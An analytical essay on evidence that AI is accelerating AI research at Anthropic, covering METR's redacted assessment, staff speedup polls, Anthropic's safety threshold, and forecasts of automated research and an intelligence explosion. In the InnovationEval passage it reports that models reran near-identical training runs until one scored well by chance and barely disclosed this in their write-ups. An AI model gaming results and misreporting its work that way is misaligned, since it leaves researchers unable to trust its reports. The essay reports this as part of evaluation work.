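Kwa's estimate would be higher if it included any help AI gives with work other than coding. If AI made that work even 1.3x as fast, the basic result would rise from 2.83x to 3.22x, and the result with Rush's discounts from 1.63x to 1.86x.

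There is some evidence that AI can help researchers choose what to do next. Anthropic took 129 moments from early 2026 when a researcher working with Claude had gone in an unhelpful direction, and had various models suggest a next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how each session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In another 127 moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. AI might therefore save researchers from some bad decisions, but these percentages can't be converted into a speedup.

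### From researcher uplift to the pace of AI progress

Faster researchers still have to wait for experiments. To account for this, Kwa uses another Cobb-Douglas function, which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had applied to the 4x survey result. It raises researchers' speed (labor) to the power 0.55 and the computing power for their experiments (compute) to the power 0.45. Hiring twice as many people would help much less than making everyone twice as fast.

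If compute stays the same, Kwa's 2.83x uplift makes research 2.83^0.55, or 1.77, times as fast. Doubling the pace of research would take an uplift of about 3.5x, which Kwa guessed in July might happen within a year or so. In Kwa's basic model, that uplift would require about 12x as much code, all of it as useful as before. Kwa uses the difference between uplift and research speed to reconcile an uplift above 2x with Anthropic's April statement about its overall pace.

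That explanation leaves out the third of AI progress that Greenblatt attributes to larger training runs. Once that third is included, a 1.77x speedup in research makes overall progress only about 1.5x as fast, and doubling the overall pace takes an uplift of 5.3x. This makes Anthropic's statement even easier to reconcile with Kwa's estimate. But it also means an uplift of 3.5x would fall short of Anthropic's threshold of a doubled pace, although Kwa suggests it would be enough.

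The exponents add up to 1 because Greenblatt assumes that making both researchers and experiments X times faster would make research X times faster. The split between labor and compute is a guess, and the two ends of his plausible range give very different results.

| Labor exponent | Research progress at 2.83x uplift | Uplift that doubles research progress | Uplift that doubles the overall pace |
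|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.37x | 10x | 21x |
| 0.55 | 1.77x | 3.5x | 5.3x |
| 0.7 | 2.07x | 2.7x | 3.7x |

Greenblatt's model is a simplified version of one from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He says that in the group's own model, doubling the overall pace would take an uplift of around 8x.

Cobb-Douglas may also be the wrong function for labor and compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses the more general CES function, in which a low σ means researchers can do little without more compute. With σ at 0.5 and Greenblatt's weights, an uplift of 2.83x would make research 1.55x as fast, not far below the Cobb-Douglas result. But doubling the speed of research would take an uplift of 11x, and no uplift could make research more than 2.2x as fast without extra compute. Greenblatt thinks the truth is closer to Cobb-Douglas, at least for changes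 of less than 30x. The choice of function matters more for forecasts of very large uplifts than for estimates of the present one.

Kwa says compute triples every year, which by Greenblatt's rule multiplies research effort by 3^0.45, or about 1.6x, each year. If compute grew 8x over two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5x, research effort would be 5.1x as large. Models might not improve 5.1x as fast, because the rule doesn't account for the fact that new ideas tend to get harder to find.

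Growth in compute also makes it harder to tell how much acceleration to credit to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers get faster has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments. If labor and compute grow by the same factor, then with Greenblatt's exponents, labor accounts for 55% of the growth in research effort and compute for 45%. Tadepalli concludes that AI directly accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration. But if Anthropic bought the compute because AI had made its researchers faster, AI is still an indirect cause of the rest.

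Cotra runs the calculation backwards, estimating researcher uplift from the pace of progress. She starts from METR's November estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Because training compute also drives progress, she reasons that algorithms must have been improving 2x to 3x as fast. If labor and experiment compute matter equally, researcher uplift must be the square of that, or 4x to 9x. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra thinks the uplift might have needed to reach about 10x by the autumn.

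These figures are far above Kwa's, partly because they describe a later period with stronger models, but AI coding alone probably doesn't explain the difference. In Kwa's basic model, reaching Greenblatt's 5.3x would take 28x as much equally useful code, or the reported 8x increase in code combined with a 3.5x speedup on everything else. If Anthropic's pace really has doubled, either AI now helps its researchers with much more than code, or extra computing power explains a good part of the acceleration.

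## The outside investigation of research speed at Anthropic

The estimate that Anthropic's pace has doubled comes from METR, which spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and published its assessment on 5 November 2026. METR measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving, so nobody had to guess how long a task would have taken without AI. But it had to use the company's earlier trend as the baseline and judge how much of the change AI had caused. Anthropic has kept most of the evidence for that judgment secret.

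### What METR could see and publish

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the project from 12 August to 29 October. It interviewed about fifteen people at Anthropic and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Claude for free, mostly for data analysis.

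METR called its access unprecedented. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, METR lists what it could see, including data on the main stages of training, Anthropic's own analyses of AI speedups, and forecasts for a future model. But Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. METR had Anthropic's scores for those models but could not test them itself.

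METR chose its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any information that was not already public. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose whether its findings depended on removed material. METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks.

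Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. METR disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. Because of this conflict of interest, a colleague without one reviewed the member's work.

### From benchmark scores to a pace of progress

METR's main public measure is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's original index combines results from many benchmarks, so that researchers can compare models that took different tests. It gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, and chooses the values that best fit the formula

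expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (ability − difficulty)))

Here s determines how sharply scores on a benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The index is a model's ability on a more convenient scale.

To get from ability to pace, METR plotted the scores of Anthropic's models against time and compared two slopes:

acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 / points gained per year from March 2024 to October 2025

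The investigation found that Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast in the year to October 2026 as they had before, making as much progress as they would have in 23 months at the old rate. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a set of comments on METR's graph, gives the recent slope as about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier slope of about 15.

The slopes depend on the models' dates as much as on their scores. METR knew when each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees, so it could put released and unreleased models on the same timeline. Dating old models by their public launch and new ones by their first internal use would have made recent progress look faster than it was.

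The 95% confidence interval for the 1.9x estimate runs from 1.5x to 2.8x. But Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x, and most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

This assumption matters so much because it determines how much ability a gain near the top of a benchmark represents. In the formula above, with s = 1, going from 50% to 55% takes 0.2 units of ability, while going from 90% to 95% takes 0.75. If scores rose in a straight line with ability, the two gains would count equally. The latest models score near the top of many benchmarks, so a curve that stretches this part of the scale makes recent progress look faster.

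Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4x. METR suggests that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which could make the lower figure misleading. METR does not say either explanation is correct, so 1.4x is a serious alternative to the main estimate.

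Another dispute is whether the trend became steeper or jumped once, when Anthropic built its first Mythos model. Mowshowitz thinks that a single jump could explain the data from the public models alone, but that the newer internal models rule it out. Adding them raised the estimate to 1.9x, from the roughly 1.7x that Anthropic had published in the system card for a Haiku model.

There could also have been both a jump and a steeper trend. When dprkay redrew the graph with a jump at Mythos, the later slope was 1.63x the earlier one. Delaying the change by ten weeks, to give researchers time to make use of the new model, raised the ratio to 1.69x. These are informal fits to a few points, but they show that the data are compatible with a substantial acceleration well short of a doubling. dprkay guesses that Anthropic's pace was about 1.5x for much of 2026 and reached 2x only recently.

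Considering all the evidence, most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3x or 3x. That range is a judgment rather than a confidence interval, and it is based partly on the evidence that readers cannot see. The summary line of ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) describes Anthropic as developing its AI systems "twice as quickly as last year", which omits the uncertainty and the restriction to well-specified tasks.

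### Compute, hiring and the share due to AI

Larger training runs produce better models, so faster growth in training compute could have sped up Anthropic's progress without any help from AI. Growth at the old rate could not explain the acceleration, because it was already contributing to the earlier pace of progress. After reviewing the company's figures, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

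That conclusion does not cover the compute researchers use for experiments, so Tadepalli could still be right that Anthropic had good reason to give its faster researchers more of it. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, writes that only labor has accelerated, not compute growth, but METR's finding about training compute doesn't establish this for the compute used in experiments.

METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, perhaps about 80%, but calls this subjective estimate substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, notes that Anthropic redacted the reasons for this conclusion.

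If the pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8x. If AI is responsible for only half of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.5x.

One researcher told METR in an interview that people used to skip some experiments because coding up a single idea could take one or two days, and that with AI they test many more ideas. Faster coding could plausibly speed up research in this way, if enough of the extra ideas are worth testing.

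Other staff had different explanations. Two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring, according to dprkay, and one of them considered it the biggest factor. A third researcher favored a cause other than AI, but Anthropic redacted what it was. Like compute, hiring can explain an acceleration only if the pace of hiring increased or the company began to hire much better people. METR had the company's headcount data and still attributed most of the acceleration to AI, but Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI had contributed.

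AI mostly helped people rather than working alone. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, though researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon.

### Anthropic's own estimates and its safety threshold

Anthropic's public estimates were lower than METR's for most of 2026. In April the company said that AI's effect was well short of doubling its pace of research. Brinsa writes that in its August risk report, the company said AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its speed.

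Anthropic also let METR read a private version of the report, which was less definite than the public one. Its central estimate was just below 2x. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2x. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97x. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

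METR's criticism is fair. The public statement may have been true, but the difference between 1.97x and 2x is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any of these estimates, and a reader could easily have concluded that Anthropic was still some distance from a doubling. Even in late September, according to Mowshowitz, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave the speedup as "at least" 1.5x. That minimum is compatible with the private estimate, but it makes the acceleration sound smaller.

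The exact speedup factor matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra's summary of the version that took effect in July 2026, meeting the threshold has two conditions. The company must observe or expect research at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI must be a plausible cause.

METR's estimate does not show whether Anthropic's pace is high enough. METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. If Anthropic's models gained an average of 15 points a year but had sustained 18 points a year for a long period, a pace of 29 points a year would be 1.9x the average but only 1.6x the fastest sustained rate. The policy also covers capabilities in general, while METR's conclusion is about well-specified tasks.

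The requirement about the cause is easier to meet, because AI would still be a plausible cause if the true share were somewhat lower than METR's 80%.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the assessment, covers the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from these models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In its review of the February risk report, METR (2026) had complained that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that research would accelerate substantially before AI fully automated it, which had become the main question by August.

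Anthropic moved closer to METR's view in November. In the filing for its stock market listing, it first told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's assessment and the policy and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy counts an expected doubling as much as an observed one, which let Anthropic accept the consequences of crossing the threshold without agreeing that AI had already doubled its pace.

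### What the 12x poll adds

In the October polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff used emoji reactions to estimate how much faster the company's best internal model made them at their own work. The average was about 12x. METR treated the answers as very loose evidence, but they are still worth comparing with the measured pace, because a true 12x speedup should have visible effects.

If AI really made every researcher 12x as fast at everything, Greenblatt's rule for combining labor and compute implies that research would go 12^0.55, or about 3.9x, as fast. Larger training runs account for a third of progress and would not speed up, so the overall pace would be about 2.9x. That is well above METR's central estimate of 2x but just inside the range that would not have surprised METR.

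The table applies the same rule in reverse, assuming that faster researchers caused the whole acceleration and that compute kept growing at its old rate.

| Overall pace | Basis | Researcher uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | Low figure that would not surprise METR | 2.0x |
| 1.4x | Index with all developers' models | 2.4x |
| 1.9x | Main benchmark estimate | 4.7x |
| 2x | METR's overall judgment | 5.3x |
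| 3x | High figure that would not surprise METR | 12.4x |

So METR's evidence is compatible with anything from a doubling of researchers' speed to slightly more than the 12x the staff reported. Its central estimate suggests that 12x is more than double the true speedup, but this depends on the labor exponent of 0.55, which is a guess. A true 12x would raise the overall pace to only 1.7x with an exponent of 0.3, the lowest Greenblatt considers somewhat plausible, and to 4.1x with 0.7, the highest.

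The two numbers also cover different periods. The poll was about the best model in October, while the 1.9x is an average over the preceding year, and staff had weaker models for much of that time. Work people do with a new model also takes months to affect the scores of its successors. A 12x uplift in October could therefore fit with a lower average pace over the year, though the pace should then rise noticeably in the following months.

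Cotra thinks the two figures agree well, because the uplift of about 10x she inferred from the doubled pace is close to what staff reported. But she calls her estimate very uncertain, so many possible poll results would have seemed consistent with it.

The comparison shows that people can feel 12x faster without their company's models improving 12x as fast. An experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run, and Brinsa points out that ten quick experiments can all produce nothing worth keeping. The comparison can't show whether the staff were right. If they were thinking mainly of tasks that AI had made very quick, 12x could be an honest answer but far above their researcher uplift.

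### Whether Anthropic was catching up

Anthropic may also look fast now partly because it used to be slow. In a response to METR's assessment later added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) argues that the rate of improvement of OpenAI's models roughly doubled in 2024, around the time OpenAI introduced reasoning models. These models learn through reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) to work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's models show no such change in 2024, but their rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025.

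Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's acceleration. nostalgebraist therefore asks why large-scale reasoning training, the cause of OpenAI's acceleration, could not also explain Anthropic's, since Anthropic may have adopted it later. Each company seems to have sped up only once. If the whole industry had benefited first from reasoning models and then again from AI assistance, one might expect its leading models to be improving at four times the original rate.

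Other data support part of this argument. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time reasoning models and reinforcement learning became important. It estimated separately that reasoning models had improved two to three times as fast as other models, after an initial jump. A new training method can therefore double the pace of progress for a long time, even if AI contributes little to the research.

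METR agrees that factors other than AI probably mattered a great deal in late 2025, and it lists an unusually slow earlier period as one reason the true acceleration might be lower than its estimate. METR and nostalgebraist disagree about what has kept the pace high since then. METR thinks it is now mostly AI, but its reasons are redacted, so nostalgebraist's explanation remains a serious possibility for anyone who has only the public evidence.

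Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model with extended reasoning, in February 2025, about eight months before the company's trend changed. nostalgebraist's explanation therefore holds only if Anthropic scaled up this kind of training later. That is possible. Anthropic's records of its training compute for reinforcement learning would show whether it happened, and METR saw data of this kind.

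Davidson thinks AI contributed a large share of research labor, but he also attributes some of the faster progress to reinforcement learning, which made the same research effort more productive. The more of the acceleration reinforcement learning explains, the weaker the evidence that AI was speeding up Anthropic's researchers.

Future scores should help show which explanation is right. After OpenAI's trend changed in 2024, its models improved at a steady new rate. If Anthropic's models do the same, a single change in training method would be enough to explain the shift. If the trend instead keeps getting steeper as Anthropic's models improve, that would be better evidence that AI is speeding up the company's research.

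### Narrow tasks and hidden evidence

The AECI, like benchmarks in general, mostly measures performance on tasks with a clear goal and a definite way to grade the result. METR is uncertain how closely this performance tracks wider real-world ability. If companies increasingly train their models on benchmark-like problems, the scores could rise faster than the models' usefulness. Benchmark designers also respond to new models by writing harder tests, which dprkay suggests could affect the shape of the trend.

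Anthropic's models are also approaching the maximum score on the benchmarks in the index, which makes their scores harder to interpret. A model that goes from 96% to 98% has halved its failures, but some of the remaining questions may have wrong answers in the answer key or be impossible to solve.

The best reply is that METR also relied on interviews and internal measures of training and research. The benchmark analysis is only the part of its case that it could publish in full. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the full case is stronger.

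METR writes that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. This evidence persuaded most of METR's team that the pace of research had roughly doubled, but it did not rule out 1.3x or 3x.

Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal", as METR acknowledges. One reason to trust it is that METR has publicly criticized two of Anthropic's risk reports. Another is that, according to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it was probably not looking for evidence to confirm what it already believed. But METR needs the cooperation of AI companies for work like this, and it notes that it could lose access if it criticizes their redactions.

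Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who is responsible for its safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

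This is a reasonable argument for withholding current research methods, but a weaker one for withholding measurements that would reveal little about how the company achieved its results. Anthropic could also let a second outside group examine the same evidence. Mowshowitz favors a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena the company, which would give lawmakers the full report without revealing it to competitors.

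## What the gap implies for automating AI research soon

After METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, several forecasters predicted that AI would be able to take over AI research in 2027. Skeptics expect people to remain essential for much longer, partly because large claimed speedups from AI have so often turned out to be smaller when measured.

### The case for slow automation

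Skeptics argue that people who use AI overstate how much it helps them, and that the gains researchers have measured are modest. They conclude that AI will automate research slowly, because modest help with tasks is far from doing the research itself.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who see AI as a "normal technology" whose effects will spread gradually, make a careful version of this argument. In September 2026, Narayanan commented on a chart in which Anthropic rates how far AI has automated the company's work. He wrote that delegating a task to AI is different from automating it, and that automating tasks is different from automating a whole process. Even automating a process does not necessarily speed up progress, and faster progress does not necessarily lead to an explosion in AI's abilities.

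Narayanan's main precedent is software engineering. He says that AI now writes nearly all the code on many teams, but that these teams ship software only moderately faster, with unclear benefits for users. Records of released software support him. A year earlier, many people had expected output to explode once AI wrote that much of the code.

He also cites what he calls the production-progress paradox, in which individual researchers have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. AI could make this worse if everyone consults similar models and their ideas grow more alike. This part of the argument does not depend on self-reports being wrong, because a researcher could get through three times as much work without discovering any more than before.

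### How much exaggeration a doubled pace allows

Evidence from 2026 still supports the premise that self-reports overstate AI's effect, though the actual effect could still be large. METR could not confirm any of the tenfold value gains it reviewed, and the 12x figure that Anthropic's staff reported in October is hard to believe for a whole job.

The table divides the staff's 12x estimate by several possible degrees of exaggeration. It then applies Redwood's formula for the pace of AI progress, with a labor exponent of 0.55 and no extra computing power.

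| Factor by which staff overstate | Researcher uplift | Pace of AI progress | Progress per year, in months at the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no exaggeration) | 12x | 2.9x | 35 |
| 2.3 | 5.2x | 2.0x | 24 |
| 4 | 3x | 1.6x | 19 |
| 6 | 2x | 1.3x | 16 |

Even if staff overstated their speedup by a factor of 2.3, the company's pace could still have doubled. With a sixfold exaggeration, Anthropic would still gain almost four extra months of progress a year. Developers in the 2025 trial misjudged their speed by a factor of about 1.5. People may misjudge bigger speedups by more than that, and the exponent is a guess, so the table can't establish the true uplift, but it does show that evidence of exaggeration isn't enough to conclude that the effect is small.

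### Are the measured gains still modest?

The premise that measured gains are modest has weakened more. Most of the trials supporting it tested tools from early 2025 or earlier, and METR's recent pilot found a speedup of 1.8x just from replacing one 2026 model with a newer one.

Data from inside AI companies now support doubts about automating AI research soon better than the old trials do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of AI's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. At 80% success, extrapolations from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found for its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. If the benchmarks implied 100 hours, the internal figures would be about 3 hours at OpenAI and 2.5 hours at Google.

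Errors in METR's time horizons are unlikely to explain a difference that large. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. The horizons' doubling time barely changed in any version of the analysis.

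A 33-fold gap may amount to a fairly short delay. Newsroom America reports that benchmark horizons had been doubling every four months, and 33x is about five doublings. If horizons on real work grew at the same rate, they would be about 20 months behind. Based on OpenAI's data from June to October 2026, Naam argues that horizons on real work are growing much more slowly, which would make the delay longer every month. But five months is a short period for projecting a trend.

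### The case for fast automation

People who expect fast automation reply that trials lag behind the tools, that research is already accelerating, and that the gains will compound.

Trials do lag, as the biology trial and METR's 2025 trial both showed, and forecasters have also had trouble keeping up. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete half of software tasks that take a person 24 hours. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. Within two months, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra had raised her year-end guess to over 100 hours. That METR estimate was very uncertain, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model.

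Greenblatt's forecast that AI would speed up progress by 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026 also looks too low. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's report that AI had raised the pace to 1.7x. Even the most aggressive August forecast from their group, the AI Futures Project, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. But METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration of only 1.3x, so Greenblatt could still be right.

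There is now evidence of acceleration from a second company, OpenAI, which published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) report that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

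These results cover pretraining, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. The reinforcement learning that may explain Anthropic's acceleration comes later, so it can't directly explain OpenAI's. The cause could instead be larger training runs or training data that more closely resembles OpenAI's code. The results are good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining is improving faster, but they don't show that AI caused this.

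### What the forecasts assume about compounding

In November 2026, Cotra wrote that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year if the acceleration compounds. It could compound because better models make researchers faster, which lets them produce better models sooner.

How quickly this loop runs depends on how much progress it takes to double the pace again. Suppose the pace is now 2x, and call the progress models used to make in a year an "old year".

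- **The pace stays at 2x.** Two calendar years bring four old years of progress.
- **Each doubling of the pace takes twice as much progress as the one before.** The first takes two old years of progress at 2x, and the next takes four at 4x. Each lasts 12 months, so two calendar years bring six old years.
- **Every doubling takes two old years of progress.** The doublings take 12 months, then 6, then 3, and so on. Even an endless series of them would fit into 24 months.

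An explosion within a year or two requires successive doublings to stay about equally easy. A single observed doubling fits all three scenarios, so we can't use METR's estimate to tell them apart.

Compounding also has to overcome the problem Cotra describes, that easy ideas run out faster. If the uplift from AI stopped growing, the pace of progress would slow again.

Redwood's formula leaves this effect out, but without extra computing power it still requires uplift to grow about fourfold each time the pace doubles. A pace of 2x takes an uplift of 5.3x, 4x takes 22x, and 8x takes 85x. Staff at Anthropic reported uplifts of about 4x in April and 12x in October, a threefold rise in six months. If true uplift kept growing at that rate, the pace would double about every seven or eight months. These doublings would all take about the same time, whereas an explosion requires each to take less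 time than the one before. The two polls also asked different people different questions, so the rise is only weak evidence of a trend.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to predict when a company will have a "Superhuman AI Researcher". They define this roughly as the point where a company would rather use only AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers working without AI.

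| Method | Does faster research feed back into the forecast? | Predicted date |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgment in a straight line | No | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in self-reported uplift | No | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how far AI has automated its R&D tasks | No | Late 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only cases that match a 1.7x pace | Yes | February 2027 |

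Three of the four methods leave out compounding and still point to 2027 or 2028, so rejecting Cotra's extrapolation doesn't refute these forecasts. The forecasts depend more on recent trends continuing, and on those trends measuring what it takes to replace a researcher. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that self-reports may be too optimistic and that they published quickly and may have made modeling errors.

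Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, also extrapolated Anthropic's internal data. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that research could be almost fully automated by the end of that year. Narayanan's comments on Anthropic's chart point to a problem with extrapolating that far. The share of tasks at the highest level of automation, which seems to mean full autonomy, was still 0%, and a rising share at the level below can't show when AI will reach the highest level.

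Forecasters still disagree widely, but even some doubters take a fast scenario seriously. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that the AI researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

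In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030, having previously thought it was "at least the better part of a decade" away. Patel now thinks AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects other forecasts that people revised in response to the METR report. These revisions are not independent evidence, because many of them rest on that same report.

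### Tests of AI doing research alone

AI can make researchers much faster without being able to replace them. To replace them, it would have to do every essential part of the job, including choosing a question and noticing when a result is wrong. Epoch AI has divided AI R&D into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. People would still be necessary if a few essential tasks had low ratings, even if the average were high.

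AI does best on its own when the goal is clear and it can measure its progress. Prime Intellect, a company that develops AI models, held an eight-day contest on optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's internal numbers during training. Claude Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap between the starting score and the human record. The result is impressive for a model working alone, but the contest supplied the problem and the measure of success.

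The same model failed when Epoch AI asked it for a new idea. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, which tests whether AI can independently match a discovery from a recent paper it has never seen. Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of computing time on AI chips (GPUs) to invent a better way of training a model after pretraining. They had to match SDPO, a human-designed method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

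Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain by a generous count, but it also made training slower. Comparing scores after similar training times and counting only the parts that the task allowed reduced the figure to 15%. Sol also seems to have copied earlier methods rather than invented a new one.

Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and they disclosed little or nothing about this in their write-ups. Epoch's researchers had to check every result, which would use up some of the time automated research is supposed to save. Newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper still did not match its results.

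InnovationEval has so far used only one discovery, SDPO, which is a demanding one. Epoch chose SDPO when it was already a success, while many ideas that human researchers try fail. Owen and Bye answer the question in their title with "Not yet", though they also say that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, tested AI agents with less guidance, giving them the main research questions of two unpublished papers, thousands of dollars' worth of computing and six days. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents managed the engineering without help, but they gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and dismissed promising directions based on poor data. They also stopped before spending half of their budget for using AI models.

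Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their well-known views could have influenced the study, and they included collaborators who disagree with them. These collaborators did not all agree that the agents lacked creativity. Some thought the agents had become stuck on early conclusions, a problem that might be easier to fix.

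A third test suggests that AI's judgment is already good in a narrower setting. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) had models design experiments for eight research problems while a separate, fixed coding agent carried them out. The best human expert on each problem needed 2.3 times as much computing power as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score. The interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the true advantage could be small. Sherburn supplied the problems, so the test does not measure how well models choose what to study.

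TasteVal also shows how much a trend can depend on the measure. The leading models' advantage in computing power saved has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Growth in their advantage in final scores did not accelerate. The two trends can differ because extra computing power often adds little to a score near the end of a project, so a slightly better score can correspond to a large saving in computing power.

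Results on real work are weaker. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six leading models on tasks from Epoch AI's own staff, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Epoch studies AI rather than building it, so its work differs from that of an AI company. Models that miss the standard could still save time, since an employee might fix a flawed draft faster than write a new one.

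METR's update of 20 November 2026 combines both kinds of task. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly…* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's tests of public models. According to Newsroom America, METR added much longer software tasks and some that require judgment. Progress on tasks with checkable answers remained exponential, but the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

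METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but newer models such as Opus 5.5 had reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish, partly because success is a matter of opinion.

### How much work people would have to keep

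Narayanan expects people to keep doing the work that no one can specify as a task. He and Kapoor argue that if such bottlenecks persist, even a hundredfold speedup on everything else would only slightly increase the overall pace.

How much AI speeds up research depends on how much of the work it leaves to people. If AI does half of a researcher's work 100 times as fast and the other half takes as long as before, the overall speedup is just under 2x. If AI does 90% of the work that fast, the speedup is 9.2x. People could therefore remain essential to every project while research became much faster.

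If faster researchers caused all of Anthropic's acceleration, Redwood's formula implies a 5.3x uplift, so the work still done at human speed could take at most 19% of the time the whole job used to take. AI could provide that uplift and still fail every test of working alone, as long as a person supplied the missing judgment. The forecasts of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 require AI to supply that judgment too.
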